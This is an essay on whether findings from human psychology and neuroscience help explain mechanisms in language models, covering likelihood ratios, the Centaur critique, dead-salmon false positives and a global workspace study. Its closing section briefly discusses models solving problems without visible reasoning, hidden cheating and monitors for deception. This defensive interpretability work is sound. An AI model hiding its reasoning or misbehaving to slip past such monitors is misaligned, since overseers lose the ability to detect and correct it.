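$$\frac{P(M \mid R)}{P(\neg M \mid R)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\neg M)} \times \frac{P(R \mid M)}{P(R \mid \neg M)}$$

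The first ratio on the right is the odds, before anyone has observed the resemblance, that the model uses M. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the resemblance is if the model uses M than if it doesn't.

Here are two cases with invented numbers. In the first, M is whatever process leads people to misjudge the stew on the table, and R is that a model makes the same errors. Most systems that have learned that stew goes on stoves would make these errors. In the second, M is a separate route for meanings, and R is that a model paraphrases after losing its token-copying heads. Under most rival mechanisms, the model would produce nonsense instead.

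| | Errors about stew | Paraphrasing after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of R if the model uses M | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Probability of R if it doesn't | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 12 |
| Probability of M before and after | 20%, 23% | 20%, 75% |

The errors about stew are the more probable result under M, but they are much weaker evidence because the rivals predict them too.

The hardest number to estimate is the probability of R without M, because it is an average over all the rival mechanisms $A_i$:

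$$P(R \mid \neg M) = \sum_i P(A_i \mid \neg M)\, P(R \mid A_i)$$

Suppose the researcher has overlooked the rival explanation that ablation makes the model generally less precise, and that an imprecise model tends to paraphrase. If this rival accounts for a quarter of the probability that M is false, and predicts paraphrasing with a probability of 0.85, the average probability of paraphrasing if M is false rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The probability of M is then 38% instead of 75%. Feucht and colleagues also moved the meaning of "child" from one pair of languages to another, which matters because a general loss of precision would not predict that result.

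A long list of resemblances may provide little more evidence than a single one. If a model makes ten human-like errors because it learned them all from human text, the last nine add almost nothing. If the ten results were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, they would raise the probability of M from 20% to 61%.

The human finding mostly affects the starting probability. If people use M, then M can produce the behaviour, and at least one system has acquired M. Suppose this raises the probability that a model uses M from 5% to 20%. Starting from 5%, the paraphrasing result would have raised the probability to only 39%. A researcher whose hypothesis comes from a disputed theory, such as dual-process theory, should therefore start with a lower probability.

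### The case against human parallels

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) argues that people and networks use different representations. Small networks do modular addition by methods that aren't taught in school. Image classifiers rely heavily on texture, where people rely on shape. Language models predict the next token better than people do, so they probably use regularities in text that people don't notice. If such representations are common, a researcher who looks only for human concepts will miss much of what a network does, and may describe the rest with human concepts that don't fit.

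These examples show that parallels can fail, but not how often. Modular addition is also an unusual task for a person. The argument is probably strongest for tasks where models far outperform people, because a human mechanism couldn't explain the difference.

The evidence is also limited in scope. The best brain evidence concerns regions that process language, but a person planning a holiday uses much more of the brain than these. Even a perfect match between a forward pass and the language network would not tell us how a model plans.

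The critique of Centaur concerns the likelihood ratio. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on over ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments, and its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) argues that because Centaur's developers optimised it to match human behaviour, we should expect a match whatever mechanism it uses. The paper calls inferring human-like computation from human-level behaviour the "ascription fallacy".

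On one of Centaur's tasks, which psychologists use to study how people learn from rewards, other language models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. These models had not been fine-tuned on the task and only retrieved information about its structure. Models without this fine-tuning also matched brain scans well.

This is good evidence that a close match doesn't require Centaur's training. It doesn't show that Centaur's mechanism differs from people's, since the other models might also share people's mechanism. Centaur also made accurate predictions for some kinds of experiment unlike those in its training data, which is slightly better evidence of a shared mechanism than a match on familiar ones. Still, several different mechanisms could generalise this way.

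Looking inside the network doesn't remove the problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested a huge number of locations without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

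A human theory can make this worse by providing a ready explanation for a chance result. If a model has 1,000 heads and each has a 1% chance of passing some test by luck, about ten will pass. Someone looking for a "conflict detector" could pick whichever of the ten has the most suggestive examples. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network would show how many heads to expect to pass by chance.

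### The case for using them

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare the field with psychology in the 1950s. Behaviourists tried to explain human behaviour entirely through stimuli and responses. They couldn't account for how people learn language, solve problems or hold information in working memory, so in the 1960s psychologists turned to internal representations and processes. Davies and Khakzar argue that most research on deep learning still makes the behaviourist assumption, and that interpretability could bring about a similar revolution.

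They divide the work into *semantic interpretation*, which studies what a network represents, and *algorithmic interpretation*, which studies what it does with those representations. The history is encouraging because psychologists learned a good deal about hidden processes from indirect evidence, and interpretability researchers can inspect and change every activation. But the history mainly supports borrowing psychologists' questions and distinctions, and doesn't show that networks contain the mechanisms psychologists found.

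Human findings can also suggest what to look for in a network. Davies and Khakzar note that large models have millions of neurons and that there is no generally accepted way to choose which to study. In 2024, Vilas and colleagues proposed a framework for interpretability that draws on cognitive neuroscience. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, credit them with distinguishing bottom-up methods, which isolate a circuit and then work out what it does, from top-down methods, which start with candidate algorithms and look for them in the network. Sun and Toneva describe the choice of candidates as highly ad hoc, and for complex tasks it is often unclear how to find any. Psychology has been proposing and testing candidates for decades, which is perhaps the best reason to use it.

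In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) answer two arguments for dismissing the question of LLM cognition. The first is that a language model is "just a next-token predictor". They reply that a simple objective can produce a complex system, and that one could equally call people "just next-child producers", since evolution selected them for reproducing. The second is that a model is just a machine. If this means that only humans can have cognition by definition, it also rules out cognition in animals, and biologists have learned a lot by dropping that assumption.

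These replies are convincing, but they show only that the starting probability shouldn't be close to zero. Hussain and colleagues make no positive case that models have cognition, and they set aside whether such cognition would be human-like.

Lampinen takes a middle position in *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*. In Lampinen's experience, cognitive scientists contribute by designing good experiments, thinking of alternative explanations and reducing a complex phenomenon to a simple case. Lampinen has seldom found their specific insights about the architecture of the mind as useful.

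Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, although nobody trained them specifically to do so. Lampinen's colleague Stephanie Chan suspected that this ability comes from two well-known properties of language. Most words are rare, and a word that appears once in a document is likely to appear there again. Rare words are hard to memorise, and repetition within a document makes it useful to look back at the context. Chan trained models from scratch on data that varied these properties and found that the two together were enough to produce the ability. Her hypothesis came from linguistics and was about the training data rather than the brain.

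Lampinen's own studies of whether explanations help models learn are a good example of how to use controls. They compared explanations with true but irrelevant statements, and with the same explanations attached to the wrong problems. If explanations had helped only because they added text, these controls would have helped just as much.

Lampinen also recommends *mixed models*, which are regressions that account for repeated measurements of the same person or item. The study of capitals needed one that accounted for items as well as people.

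Lampinen's position fits the evidence on memory and reading better than either extreme. Psychology's most useful contribution to the research on concept heads was a pattern of damage to test for, and that test works whether or not models read as people do.

### Five principles for claims about mechanisms

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, break the path from an observation to a mechanism into five principles. A preliminary principle, which they number zero, is that every finding depends partly on how the researcher measured it. The five principles correspond to these questions:

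| Question | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. What is the right thing to study: a neuron, a head, a circuit or a pattern across many units? | In the prefrontal cortex, a group of neurons can carry information about a task even without the neurons that individually respond to it. |
| 2. Does the system use the information? | Researchers can decode the category of an object from much of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise it. |
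| 3. What does the component do? | An ablation may affect behaviour in the same way under several accounts of the component's job. |
| 4. How do the components depend on each other? | A list of components and their jobs leaves out how they work together. |
| 5. What stays the same across conditions, training runs or models? | Individual features from sparse autoencoders may change between training runs, while the subspaces they occupy stay the same. |

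Experiments on birdsong show why the third question is difficult. A zebra finch sings worse as soon as researchers suddenly silence a certain region of its brain, but its singing recovers after they destroy the region permanently. Sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream, so its immediate effect exaggerates the silenced region's role in singing. Artificial neural networks can have the opposite problem, because later components may partly compensate for an ablated attention head and make it look less important than it is.

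An experiment on mice shows how to answer the fourth question. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in both halves of its motor cortex predicts which movement it will make. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Together, these results show that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one half alone could not have shown.

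Researchers could ask all five questions about both a person and a model, but they would get much better answers about the model. In people, they can study the effects of injuries and, in some patients, stimulate the brain directly. They can't choose 20 neurons, replace their activity with activity recorded during another sentence and see what the person says. To answer questions three and four about people, they would often have to rely on animal studies or behavioural experiments.

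The fifth question comes closest to testing for a shared component, if we treat the person and the model as two implementations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues are more cautious. They regard a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the world outside it, which researchers must then test with independent evidence. The same caution should apply when someone proposes a human mechanism for a model.

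### Testing whether two models share an interpretation

Sun and Toneva's method tests whether two networks use the same algorithm without requiring anyone to specify it. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Suppose we want to compare networks A and B on some task. The method has three steps:

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. These variants should still use the original algorithm.
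2. Check whether one variant of A has representations closer to another variant of A than to a variant of B, and score 1 if so and 0 if not. Do the same starting from B.
3. Repeat this $n$ times, add up the scores to get $s$, and compute the *congruity*:

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the algorithms differ, variants should nearly always be closer to others of their own kind. If both checks score 1 every time, $s/n$ is 2 and the congruity is 0. If the algorithms are the same, each check should score 1 about half the time, so $s/n$ and the congruity should both be about 1. With 100 repetitions and a total score of 130, the congruity is 0.7.

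Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms as transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms were based on sorting and two on counting, and they made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected broad similarities between algorithms.

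Sun and Toneva then used sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Some pairs across the families scored higher than expected, and they are not sure why.

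Nobody can currently run this test on a person and a model. It would require variants of the person's brain with irrelevant parts changed, and a complete enough recording of the person's representations. Other people wouldn't work as the variants. Two brains share anatomy, and a scanner distorts both in similar ways, so they would probably resemble each other more than either resembles a transformer, even if all three used the same algorithm. Low congruity would then tell us almost nothing about whether the person and the model use the same algorithm. This was less of a concern in the list task, because the variants had different architectures.

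Researchers could instead build a network that implements a psychological theory, such as the context model of free recall, and compare a language model with that network. High congruity would suggest that the language model works as the theory describes. Psychologists would still have to establish that the theory also describes people.

### What makes a parallel useful

The likelihood ratio, the dead salmon and the five principles suggest four criteria for a useful human parallel:

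- **An advance prediction.** Before searching, the researchers state which component the human theory implies and what result would count against it. People show so many effects that it is easy to find one to match almost any result afterwards.
- **A causal test.** Changing the component changes the behaviour the theory says it should, and leaves other behaviour mostly intact.
- **A rival excluded.** At least one plausible alternative predicts a different result. An association learned from text and general damage from ablation are rivals in most of these studies.
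- **A gain over searching without the parallel.** The human finding leads researchers to something that an ordinary search would have missed or found later.

A claim can meet the other criteria and still gain nothing from psychology. For example, induction heads would matter to in-context learning even if nobody had ever studied free recall.

The gain is also less likely than one might expect to come from knowing where to look, because attribution patching can estimate the effect of every neuron at once. Narrowing 1,000 heads down to 50 may therefore save little time. But attribution patching needs suitable pairs of prompts, and a human finding can suggest which situations to contrast and what else to measure. To measure the gain, one group could search with the human theory and another without it, using the same model and computing budget, and then compare how many of their findings pass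 causal tests.

### A recent test case

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which starts from global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness. According to this account, the brain has many specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious, meaning available for report and reasoning, when it enters a shared workspace that many processors can read.

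The researchers took five properties from the theory. People can report what is in the workspace, call it to mind deliberately, reason with it and use it for many different tasks, while most processing happens outside it. They used only the first property, reportability, to search for representations, and then tested for the other four.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer $\ell$, it averages how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same and later positions:

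$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's last step gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe one of the best experiments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The theory predicts this split between flexible and automatic uses of the same information, and general damage to the model would not produce it.

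Gurnee and colleagues also derived a new training method. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then training it to state ethical principles when interrupted should improve its behaviour even when it isn't interrupted. The training did improve its behaviour, and ablating the new representations largely removed the improvement.

The study therefore does well on prediction and causal tests, but excluding rival explanations is harder. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow in a consistent way as they pass through the network. They argue that this explains earlier results with the lens, but take no position on whether these directions form a global workspace. If the lens selects influential directions, it is less surprising that those directions affect many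 tasks.

The resemblance to people is also partial. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, point out that information enters the human workspace in a sudden, all-or-none way, which the study has not fully demonstrated in Claude. They also note that Claude's workspace holds about 25 concepts, compared with three or four items in human working memory, though later analyses reduced this estimate to about six coherent ideas. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through recurrent loops, which a transformer largely lacks.

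The gain is the hardest criterion to judge. Someone who simply wanted a better logit lens could have invented the Jacobian lens, since it corrects for the way representations change between layers. The theory contributed mainly by suggesting experiments like the one with Spanish and French.

### The turn towards practical work

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models. Another is that developers need to investigate why models misbehave. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift a year earlier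 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

With this turn, the most important criterion is how much a theory of human cognition improves on an ordinary search. A monitor that detects hidden cheating is useful whether or not people cheat by the same mechanism. If such a theory inspires a monitor, developers should compare the monitor with a simple probe trained on examples of the same misbehaviour, counting the misses and false alarms of both on new cases.

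Investigating why a model misbehaved still requires causal tests. Finding a representation of "fraud" during the misbehaviour doesn't show that the representation caused it, and if developers fix the wrong cause, the problem will probably return.

Rival explanations matter because these tools describe activations in human words, which are easy to over-interpret. In Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the lens produced "fake" and "fraud" when Claude read fabricated search results, and signs of panic appeared in some safety tests. But the "animal" dimension also responded to cages, and a monitor for deception may respond when a model is only reading a novel about a con artist, so its tests should include such novels.
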